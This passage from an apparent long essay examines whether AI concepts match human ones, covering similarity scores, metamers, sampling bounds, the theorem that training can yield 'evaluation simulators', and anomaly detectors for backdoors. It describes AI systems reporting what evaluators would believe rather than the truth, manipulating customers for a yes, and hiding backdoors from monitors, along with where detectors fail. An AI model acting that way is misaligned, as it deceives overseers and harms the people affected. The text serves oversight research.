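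On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent, while six openly available models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training, which explains part of any gap. In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the loss in performance from the layer did not grow as the models got larger. All these results are the developers' own, and nobody yet knows whether they hold for much larger models.

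The named concepts do affect what the model writes. After special training, adding a concept's vector to the model's activations usually made the concept appear in the text, though the text became somewhat less fluent. This gives evidence about a concept's role that labels alone can't provide. But the concept layer comes after the rest of the network, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. Suppose the model reads the transcript of the roofer's sale and a concept named "deception" stays inactive. A checker can tell that the named concept had no direct effect on the output, but not whether the network failed to detect the lie or represented it under one of the unnamed concepts.

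## Whether a high similarity score rules out mismatches that matter

The views described so far first disagree about how much a high similarity score proves. A high score makes it very unlikely that a system's concepts are wholly unlike people's, but a checker usually wants to know whether one particular concept is in the wrong place. The score is a poor guide to that because it is an average over the whole table.

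### One misplaced concept among a thousand

Each of 1,000 concepts appears in 999 of the 499,500 distances between them, or 0.2 per cent. Suppose a system's table matches the human one exactly, except that one concept's distances are unrelated to the human ones, though just as spread out. The correlation between the two tables is then about 1 − 0.002 = 0.998. It falls slowly as more concepts go astray:

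| Misplaced concepts, of 1,000 | Distances affected (%) | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 19.0 | 0.810 |

Even with a similarity score of 0.81, one concept in ten could be in a random place. A checker would probably be very pleased with that score, because the best vision models that Takahashi and colleagues compared with people scored about 0.5.

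The faulty concept of choice would be even harder to notice, because most of its distances are right. If it differs from the human concept only in its distances from 20 others, such as lying, pressure and fraud, the correlation falls by about 0.00004. Roads and Love found that larger sets of concepts make it easier to pair up two whole systems. However, a larger set also makes a single exception harder to see, because each concept accounts for only 2/*n* of the distances among *n* concepts.

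Comparing verdicts has a similar problem. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) warns that people and models may seem to agree on clear images only because errors are rare. If a person and a model each label 98 per cent of pictures correctly, they agree on at least 96 per cent, even if they never make the same mistake.

### Searching for disagreement

Instead of waiting for a random sample to include the exceptions, researchers can search for them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this by setting two networks against each other. In their first experiment, a program started with random noise and adjusted the image until one network, A, saw a handwritten 7 and another, B, saw a 3. A simple version of the score it tried to raise is

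*c*(*x*) = min{P_A(7 | *x*), P_B(3 | *x*)}

If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and B gives "3" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. The score is high only when both networks are confident. A person who sees one digit in the image can't agree with both networks.

Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Conventional classifiers were better at predicting their answers on the ordinary digits, but a model that had learned what each digit looks like was best over the whole set. Someone who tested the models only on ordinary digits would have ranked them wrongly. None of the nine models predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

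Many of the images meant nothing to people, so they are a weak test of where one concept ends and another begins. Training a network to tell dogs from lions doesn't teach it how to classify noise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore used an image generator to produce 1,008 controversial images that people classified fairly consistently. They tested four classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes to an image that people wouldn't notice. Earlier studies had suggested that this training makes networks more human-like.

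For each picture, ten people chose between the opposite answers given by two classifiers. The classifiers agreed with individual people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers' average was bound to be 50 per cent, because every choice matched one classifier and not the other. But a classifier that drew its borders where people do would have scored about 85 per cent and lowered the others' scores, and none scored above 51.3 per cent.

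Seventeen other classifiers that played no part in making the pictures give a fairer measure. They agreed with participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the classifiers' agreement with participants was a little over halfway from chance to human agreement.

Current language models also fall short, even on questions not selected for disagreement. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people using *R*², roughly the share of the variation in people's typical judgements that a model's answers account for. On text, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.55, against a human reference of 0.93. GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, no better than the much older GPT-4o at 0.52.

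### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Controversial stimuli need two networks. A checker with access to activations can search for disagreement using only one. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did so with "model metamers", which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations. They made them as follows:

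1. They showed a network a natural picture, such as a dog, and recorded its activations at one stage.
2. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels to bring the activations at that stage as close as possible to the recorded ones.
3. They kept the result only if the match was far closer than between two random pictures and the network still gave the original label.
4. They asked people to classify the result.

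If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should still see a dog. People usually recognised the metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original pictures, but recognition fell from stage to stage. For the last stages of the ten standard vision networks, it was close to chance (about 6 per cent with 16 categories), and many metamers looked like noise. Two speech networks gave the same result with sounds.

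Neither training without labels nor training on pictures chosen to reduce a network's reliance on texture made much difference to how recognisable the late-stage metamers were. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, late-stage metamers were harder to recognise than natural pictures.

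Similarity scores did little to predict these failures. One of the networks that failed ranked first on a standard benchmark of similarity to the primate visual system. Across 26 vision networks, scores on that benchmark had no statistically reliable relation to how well people recognised the metamers. Feather and colleagues reached much the same conclusion for the speech networks when they compared activations with scans of people's auditory cortex, using both regression and representational similarity analysis. This makes sense because a similarity score covers only the inputs that someone chose to compare. A network may place dogs, wolves and cats relative to one another just as people do, and still count a great deal of noise as "dog".

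The same could happen with choice and force. If a system registers only whether the customer said yes, an honest sale and a fraudulent one are metamers for it when the customer says yes in both. A search that started from the honest sale could in principle find the fraudulent one without being given any information about fraud.

How bad the mismatch looks depends partly on how one searches for it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method and found late-stage images from standard networks that other networks recognised far better than metamers. Noise-like images are therefore not representative of everything a network treats as a dog. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but found that images optimised for several networks at once can look natural.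 Feather and colleagues had also found that when people fail to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually fail too. Many of the mismatches therefore seem to be specific to one network, but they still matter to a checker who has to approve that network.

Passing the metamer test proves little by itself, because a network that output its input unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers even though it had no concepts.

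### Different features with the same arrangement

A score can also be high because the test inputs make two unrelated features vary together. For example, in a set of sales, refusals and evictions, every sale might come with a signed quote and every eviction with a court order. A system that sorted these cases by paperwork might arrange them much as people do when they sort by choice and force.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) produced this effect deliberately in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between the categories in the first network.

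The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified photographs perfectly when they had the pixel and did little better than chance when they didn't. But when the test photographs included the pixel, its similarity score with the first network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks.

The researchers then replaced the first network with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and the pixel with a small patch. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as one that had learned to recognise the objects. In a last experiment, they used recordings from people and chose the pixel's positions without fitting them to any brain data. They only placed the pixel in nearby positions for related categories, with one part of the image for living things and another for lifeless objects. The network that relied on the pixel again matched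 the brain recordings as well as a normal one. This is the most worrying result, because many features of real pictures, such as colour and texture, probably also follow broad categories.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds explain any published result. The pixel was also easy to expose, since the similarity collapsed when they removed it, but they already knew it was there. In a large set of natural pictures, a confound may be present throughout without anyone suspecting it, which leaves no pictures without the confound to compare using the usual statistical controls.

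Someone who thinks that relations alone give a concept its content could reply that the two networks do represent the same thing. The experiments are also a problem for this view, because the relations matched on one set of pictures but not on another. Its supporters would have to say which set of pictures determines the content.

Researchers can correct for the more predictable confounds. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts CKA to account for similar pictures producing similar activations even in untrained networks. The corrected score was 0.43 for two networks with random weights, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) found that this correction does not eliminate the distortion caused by symmetries in the test inputs.

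### Complex features that leave little trace

Even with well-chosen inputs, some features hardly affect the distances. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum could detect and a highly nonlinear one. It computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the network's activations just before the output, and the nonlinear one for about 5 per cent.

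A ratio of ten to one is enough to hide a serious mismatch. Suppose that whether the customer said yes adds 10 to the squared distance between two cases, and whether the seller lied adds 1. A second system ignores lies altogether. Their squared distances are:

| Pair of cases | System that represents lies | System that ignores lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest yes, deceived yes | 1 | 0 |
| Honest no, deceived no | 1 | 0 |
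| Honest yes, honest no | 10 | 10 |
| Deceived yes, deceived no | 10 | 10 |
| Honest yes, deceived no | 11 | 10 |
| Deceived yes, honest no | 11 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.996, even though half of the cases involve a lie. If lying also added 10, the correlation would be only 0.5. But the first system's next stage can amplify a weak signal, so the system may rely on lies as heavily as on the yes when it acts.

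Lampinen and colleagues found comparable effects. A network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks even resembled networks trained on easier tasks more than they resembled one another.

The bias arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and those features take up more of the activations. Common features have the same advantage over rare ones. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that don't translate into one another. The standard example of such a feature is "exactly one of these two things is true". Deception has roughly this form, because a seller deceives a customer if he says the roof is rotten but believes it is sound, or says it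 is sound but believes it is rotten. If deception is also rare in the training records, similarity scores are especially likely to miss it.

Giving every direction in the activations equal weight doesn't solve this, since many directions contain only noise. Intervening on the activations can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose the feature using the same methods that miss weak ones.

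### What better comparisons can repair

Similarity tests can still be improved despite these results, partly through better statistics. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* treats the test inputs as a random sample, so that conclusions extend to the population they came from. This helps a checker avoid being misled by an unlucky sample, but she can still miss rare exceptions because even an accurate average hides them.

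Choosing the inputs adversarially works better. If the checker compares only the two kinds of yes in the table above, it will see that the first system represents them differently and the second represents them identically. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a similar experiment on real networks. Researchers synthesised images that preserved one network's representations but broke up features that normally occur together, and the network's CKA score with another network fell sharply.

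It also helps to compare at several levels. Giving each concept its own score, based on its 999 distances, would expose a randomly placed concept. But if only 20 of those distances were unrelated to the human ones, the score would still be about 0.98, so the checker would have to look at individual distances. Different measures may also disagree. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms and that nothing determines which mechanism is relevant. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* adds that standard measures can't distinguish networks with the same internal circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same.

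The remaining option is to give more weight to what matters. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reads a decision about each image from each system's activations and correlates the decisions, which leaves out information irrelevant to the task. Other methods reweight a network's features to fit human judgements as closely as possible. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used each of 20 networks in turn to simulate human answers, and warns that with such flexible fitting, the best-fitting network may not be the one that produced the answers. Reweighting can also make a faint trace of deception look important when the system never uses it.

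These repairs require some interpretation, but mostly of the human concept. Someone who knows that consent depends on lies, pressure and understanding can write test cases that vary each one without looking inside the system. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, similarly ask researchers to manipulate images "in theoretically motivated ways". Weighting a feature inside the network is harder because the checker must first locate it, as someone training a probe does.

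Automatic searches need even less prior knowledge, and Reznik and colleagues' method uses only the classifiers' outputs. But two systems that both ignore lies will never disagree about a fraudulent sale, so a search for controversial cases won't find one. A metamer search might, but someone would still have to recognise the fraud. Recognising it is harder than seeing that a picture of noise isn't a dog, because the transcript may not show that the roofer lied.

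Mismatches are hardest to find when they depend on a feature nobody suspects, such as the paperwork. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that some important features may be difficult to detect without knowing in advance what the system represents. A checker can use similarity scores to decide where to look first, but her evidence about consent must come from the cases she chose to test it.

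## Whether agreement on tested cases carries over to untested ones

Even a checker who chooses her cases well has to decide what a clean result tells her about all the cases she didn't try. Statistics gives a definite answer if she draws her tests at random from the cases the system will meet. Suppose the system is wrong in a proportion *p* of those cases. The chance that it gets *n* independent tests all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so she can reject any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The borderline value is

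(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. For the 1,000 verdicts about choice and force that agreed with a human panel, the limit is 0.3 per cent.

The bound is attractive because it holds for any system, and she doesn't need to know how the system works inside. But it requires independent tests. If she produces 3,000 cases by changing the names and prices in 30 stories, and the system treats each story the same way every time, she has only 30 independent tests and a bound of about 10 per cent.

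The cases the system meets later must also come from the same source as the tested ones. Suppose that one yes in 10,000 results from manipulation, and that the system gets every such case wrong. A sample of 3,000 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no manipulated yes. The checker's conclusion would be true, since the failure rate is only 0.01 per cent. But a system that needs people to say yes may start lying to them. If manipulation rises to 20 per cent of cases, the failure rate will too, even though the system's concept hasn't changed.

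If no kind of case becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of *k*. With *k* = 10, the limit after 3,000 tests without a failure is 1 per cent. In the example, manipulation becomes 2,000 times as common, so the limit is 200 per cent, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

The checker could test manipulated cases separately, but finding 3,000 of them would require searching about 30 million ordinary cases, so in practice she would write them herself. The bound would then apply only to the kinds of manipulation she thought of, in the proportions she chose.

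### Why a few questions are enough for people

Teachers draw broad conclusions about what students understand from only a few answers. A student who can define a haiku and identify two or three probably understands haikus. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

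In their notation, an interpretation *f* labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions such that

if a human interpretation *f* agrees with *f*\* on all of *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The inference from tested cases to untested ones is safe for a machine if it can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. If it can misunderstand the concept in other ways, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

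Researchers tested how often language models that can define a concept fail to apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong, and failed 40 per cent of both the writing and editing tasks. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme.

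Mancoridis and colleagues raise two objections to their own argument. The first is that a definition is too small a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see the student use the concept. They therefore required some correct classifications as well, but this only modestly improved their predictions of whether a model would answer ten further questions correctly. The second is that the tasks may be too hard for people too. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. The examples are persuasive for the rhymes, but the researchers don't report how often people who can define the concepts fail the same tasks.

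They also devised an automatic test in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and then grades its answers. About 31 per cent of the time, the grades conflicted with what the model had set out to write. They regard this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because the test misses a model that makes the same mistake twice. But a careless slip in arithmetic would also produce a conflict, even if the model understood the concept. In a simpler test, where models judged whether their own examples fitted a concept, o3-mini was the most consistent of nine models and Claude 3.5 one of the least. On the automatic test, Claude 3.5 did best and o3-mini was among the worse performers, so the two tests probably measure different defects.

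Consistency tests are useful because they don't require human labels, but they can't expose a concept that is both consistent and wrong, such as one that counts every yes as a choice.

A model may also give the right answer for a reason that fails on other cases. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to state the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 found the right colour by listing the rarest colours, sorting them by the numbers that encoded them and taking the second. Both rules give 5 on a row coded 3, 5, 8, but on a row coded 5, 3, 8, the middle colour is 3 and Claude's rule still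 gives 5.

In a study by Beger and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 solved slightly more of the puzzles than people did, but about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models received the grids as numbers while people saw pictures, and the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. When the models received pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent, so counting correct grids would have underestimated rather than overestimated how often it found the intended rule.

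All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But fewer mistakes wouldn't justify the teacher's inference unless someone also showed that the remaining ones are the kinds people make.

### A theorem about honest answers

A developer could try to go beyond sampling by training the system to report what it knows and then asking it about cases that nobody can check. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that correct feedback during training doesn't guarantee honest reports.

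A causal influence diagram can represent an AI system's training by using arrows to show how facts about the world, decisions and rewards affect one another. In one example, an AI system reads a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to each of them. Others run from the measurements to the system's answer, and from the answer to the reward. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no direct measurement of sunshine to compare with the answer.

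A variable is observable to a decision-maker if an arrow runs from it into their decision, and latent otherwise. Here, sunshine is latent for both the system and the developers, though the system may be better at inferring it.

The theorem concerns "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best available policy for their reward however the environment shifts. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams at zero. If the reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. An agent is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the correct answer. Friedl and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way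 to train honesty.

But for sunshine, the developers can reward only agreement with their own best guess. Let *Y* be the true state of the sky, *E* the developers' guess and *D* the system's answer. In simplified form, the agent might learn to pursue either of two goals:

*U* = 1 if *D* = *Y*, and 0 otherwise

*Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the developers judge sunshine by temperature. Near their station, warm days are dry and sunny, and cold days are wet and cloudy, so their guess is always right. On every training day, *E* = *Y* and both goals favour the same answer. An agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere therefore earns full reward during training. A training method that accepts any agent that earns full reward may produce this one.

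The developers then use the system in a hotter country, where it is warm even when it rains. On a warm, wet day, they would guess that the sky is sunny. An agent that pursues *U* uses the rainfall and answers "cloudy", while an agent that pursues *Ũ* knows as much about the sky but answers "sunny" because the developers would. The second agent is an "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator described earlier. The general proof follows the same steps of finding two goals that agree throughout training but differ elsewhere, then noting that an agent with the second goal passes the training.

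No number of tests at the home station would distinguish the two agents. The 3/*n* bound would be correct for both there, but the developers could learn nothing from it about the hotter country.

The result is worse if the evaluators make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose they always describe cold, bright winter days as cloudy. The agent earns more reward by copying this mistake than by telling the truth, so every robustly capable agent will copy it. Friedl and colleagues point out that random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

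### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how probable this is. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that earn full reward over the others. Real training probably does favour some, perhaps honest agents because modelling the evaluator takes extra work, or perhaps simulators because human beliefs are easier to represent than the system's own. A developer with good evidence about how training generalises could avoid the theorem's conclusion, but that evidence would have to come from something other than the rewards.

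Evidence about untested cases could come from the system's internals. The theorem covers feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide a different kind. The "Bob" experiments give some reason for hope, since probes recovered correct answers from models that were giving wrong ones.

Better observation also helps, because it can replace inference. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. The weather developers could similarly install a sunshine recorder in the hotter country. Warm, wet days would then enter the training data with correct labels, and an agent that pursued *Ũ* by copying the old guess would lose reward. But the developers would first have to suspect that such days cause trouble.

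Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, in order to set aside differences in ontology. This is their most important assumption for someone comparing concepts. The weather system has exactly the human concept of sunshine and still misreports it. Similarly, a system could have the human concept of choice, recognise that the roofer lied, and still tell its evaluators that the customer chose freely because the evaluators would think so. If the concepts also differ, it isn't even clear what an honest answer would be.

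### Noticing what the examples don't settle

A checker may not need the right answer for every untested case if the system can detect when its examples don't determine the answer. In 2016, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed two research problems of this kind, inductive ambiguity identification and conservative concepts.

In ambiguity identification, the system keeps several rules that fit its examples and asks a person when the rules give different results. To distinguish choice from force, it might keep "she said yes" and "she said yes and nobody lied to her". Both rules fit all 1,000 labelled cases and classify the next honest roof sale the same way, so the system can proceed. Because they classify the fraudulent sale differently, the system asks a person about it. In the weather example, it could keep both *U* and *Ũ* and ask about warm,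 wet days.

The difficulty is choosing which rules to keep. The rule "She said yes, unless it is a Tuesday in 2031" also fits all the examples. If the system keeps every rule that fits, then for every new case some of the rules will give different answers, so it will never stop asking. If it keeps too few, it may leave out the one people use.

A conservative concept covers only cases that closely resemble known positive examples. Suppose that in every honest sale on record, the seller made between one and four phone calls. A conservative concept of free choice would exclude a sale that took 30 calls, without anyone having to decide whether 30 calls amount to pressure. But a sale in which the seller lied during a single call would still qualify, because the concept protects only against differences in features that the system measures.

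Adding features makes the concept safer but less useful. If it excludes the most unusual 1 per cent of honest sales on each of 100 independent features, it excludes 63 per cent of honest sales in total. These would include sales to customers who merely behave unusually, such as someone who negotiates through a sign-language interpreter.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, describes a way to choose the rules. He uses "model splintering" for cases where the features behind a concept or goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the concept to the new situation. In his example, a program learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every other face has "sad", so it needn't distinguish expression from text. Once it can change the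 text, the two no longer always match, and it should produce both expression and text as candidates for what its reward meant.

Armstrong uses a simpler task to explain where the candidates come from. Each labelled image shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could equally use the upper left curve of either zero or hundreds of other details. Unlabelled images can narrow down the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, then the top and bottom digits are the features that vary separately, and the program can ignore the curves.

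This partly answers the problem of too many rules. Unlabeled sales records might show customers who agreed to buy and later demanded refunds. Those cases would distinguish agreement from contentment and give the system a reason to ask which one matters. The records would not help with fraud that nobody discovers.

When there is nobody to ask, Armstrong suggests combining the candidate meanings cautiously, for instance by adding the logarithms of an outcome's scores on each. If a system divides ten units of effort between two meanings of "happy", giving *a* units to one and *b* to the other, log *a* + log *b* is highest at five units each and falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so the best split does not ignore either meaning.

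AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that two candidates can be exact opposites. Someone might always want a high bank balance, or want a high one until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both fit the past equally well, but no outcome can satisfy both after that point. Armstrong replied that a system should disregard a sudden reversal unless there is some sign of it in the person's behaviour. He accepted that strictly opposed values don't combine well, and called the cautious combination a placeholder rather than a full method.

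The reply seems reasonable for bank balances, since people disregard similar hypotheses about the physical world. Consent is harder, because a yes obtained by deception does not count as consent, and a system that had seen only honest sales would have no evidence of this. Armstrong says no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and considers the question mainly experimental.

### How far a safe extension could go

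An argument about "automated ontology identification" is meant to show that even a modest success would have strange consequences. It starts with a hypothetical method that uses a limited set of easy cases, labelled correctly by people, to find a concept such as "the diamond is in the vault" inside a predictive model. The method is guaranteed never to output yes when the true answer is no, and to output yes correctly for at least one case outside the easy set.

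The new yes must be correct, so people can add it to the easy set, train another model and apply the method again. If they can always find another suitable model, the process can stop only when the set includes every case. A finite list of answers to simple factual questions would then have produced a system that applies human concepts correctly everywhere.

Agreement on tested cases may not carry over to untested ones, because extending a concept often depends on what people value. If surgery turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, all its organs would work, but its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth, so it would starve. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. To know that the dog no longer counts as "healthy" but the diamond still counts as "in the vault", a system would need to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds. The easy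 cases don't contain that information, so the system would have to get it from somewhere else. It would need the same information to know when to stop extending a concept.

Critics replied that the argument begins with questions that have clear answers but later includes cases where the meaning of the question is itself in doubt. If people exclude the doubtful cases, the process might settle on a larger but still limited set of cases, none of them too extreme. That would probably be enough for most purposes. For example, a planner that has to keep a diamond safe can consider only plans where it is clear whether the diamond stays safe.

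The argument's proponents acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility and that the process might never reach its end point. For example, if each round adds half as many cases as the last, the total added never exceeds twice the first addition. The argument also depends heavily on the guarantee of no false yeses, and testing can't establish a failure rate of zero. If each round had even a 0.1 per cent chance of admitting a false yes, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds would be only 37 per cent. After the first false yes, people would be training later models on a wrong answer.

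### Flagging an unusual route

The methods so far compare cases, but a checker can also compare how the system computes its outputs. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed "mechanistic anomaly detection", which flags an output when the internal computation that produced it is unusual. The checker needs a trusted set of cases that the system handles normally. In the vault example, tampering with the camera should change the predictor's internal computation even if the predicted picture stays the same, and the detector can flag the output without anyone knowing what the change means.

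A simple detector measures how far a new activation *x* lies from the trusted ones:

*d*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average trusted activation, μ, adjusted for Σ, which describes how much the numbers in trusted activations vary and how they vary together. For example, if the first number normally varies by about 10 and the second by about 1, independently of each other, a departure of 10 from the average in the first gives a distance of 1, while the same departure in the second gives a distance of 10.

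In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on models that answer correctly for Alice and use a faulty rule for Bob. They used 16 names for each role so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice, and they tested the detectors on names and questions that weren't in the trusted set. The trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. With the extra names, detection got worse or didn't improve on all but one set of questions.

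Among detectors that saw only trusted cases in advance, the best had an average AUROC of 0.85 on the language model Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 0.5. Results were often nearly perfect for arithmetic but much less reliable elsewhere:

| Questions | Mistral 7B, average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
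| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

These are averages over many detectors, and the best ones reached about 0.75 on sentiment for both models. Llama had learned to switch rules on both of the sets where detection failed, so the detectors missed real switching. The population questions are flawed because Alice's correct answers were always "true" for the easy questions and always "false" for the hard ones, but Mistral's detectors worked despite this flaw. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the method may suit low-stakes uses but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

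Detectors did about as well on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree as on those where they differ. A detector can therefore respond to an unusual way of reaching an answer even when the answer is right, which comparing verdicts could not do, though it may instead be responding to something incidental about the prompt. Different detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail together, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs, so running several of them adds little protection. Detectors that estimated the effect of changing parts of the network behaved more independently, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

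A system might also produce bad outputs while its activations look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the network's parameters and record how each change affects its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, on the trusted cases and on the new one. If the new output depends on the same machinery as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together:

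score = average over trusted cases *z* of corr(loss on *z*, loss on the new case)

For a new case, the loss measures how well the altered network predicts the original network's answer, so the checker doesn't need to know the correct answer. Suppose four changes to the network alter the loss on a trusted case by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If they alter the loss on a new case by 2, −2, 4 and −4, the correlation is 1. If they alter it by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the detector flags the case.

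Keenan and colleagues tested this method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules that someone plants in a network, such as classifying any picture with a checkerboard patch as an aeroplane. Across four datasets and seven kinds of attack on image networks, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of such defences, and the next best method averaged 0.83. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for each kind of backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations. Their evidence for other kinds of anomaly is preliminary.

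A planted backdoor is relatively easy to detect because it works separately from the network's normal machinery, whereas a mismatched concept may be part of that machinery. A system that registers only that the customer said yes processes the roofer's fraudulent sale as it would an honest one, so there is no anomaly to detect. The same is true if the checker's trusted set already contains undetected frauds, because the detector then treats the processing of such sales as normal. The detector is much more likely to work on a system that recognises the lie but approves the sale for some special reason. It can flag that sale, but a person still has to work out the reason.

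## Errors that remain after the concepts have been matched

Suppose a checker succeeds: the system's concept of choice matches the human one, and the system classifies the roofer's fraudulent sale as one where the customer had no real choice. The system may still go ahead with the sale, and the checker may not notice. The commenter who found matched concepts reassuring in 2015 added the condition that nobody makes any other errors.

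### Concepts that a system has but doesn't use

A network represents many things that have no effect on a particular decision. Suppose one number in its activations records whether the customer said yes, and another records whether anyone deceived her. A probe can detect the deception perfectly from the second number. But if the part of the network that decides whether to proceed multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, the deception has no effect on whether the system proceeds.

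To find out whether a network uses some information, a checker can delete it and see whether the behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model. They trained a probe with weights *w* to read a property from an activation *x*, then removed the part of *x* that the probe relied on:

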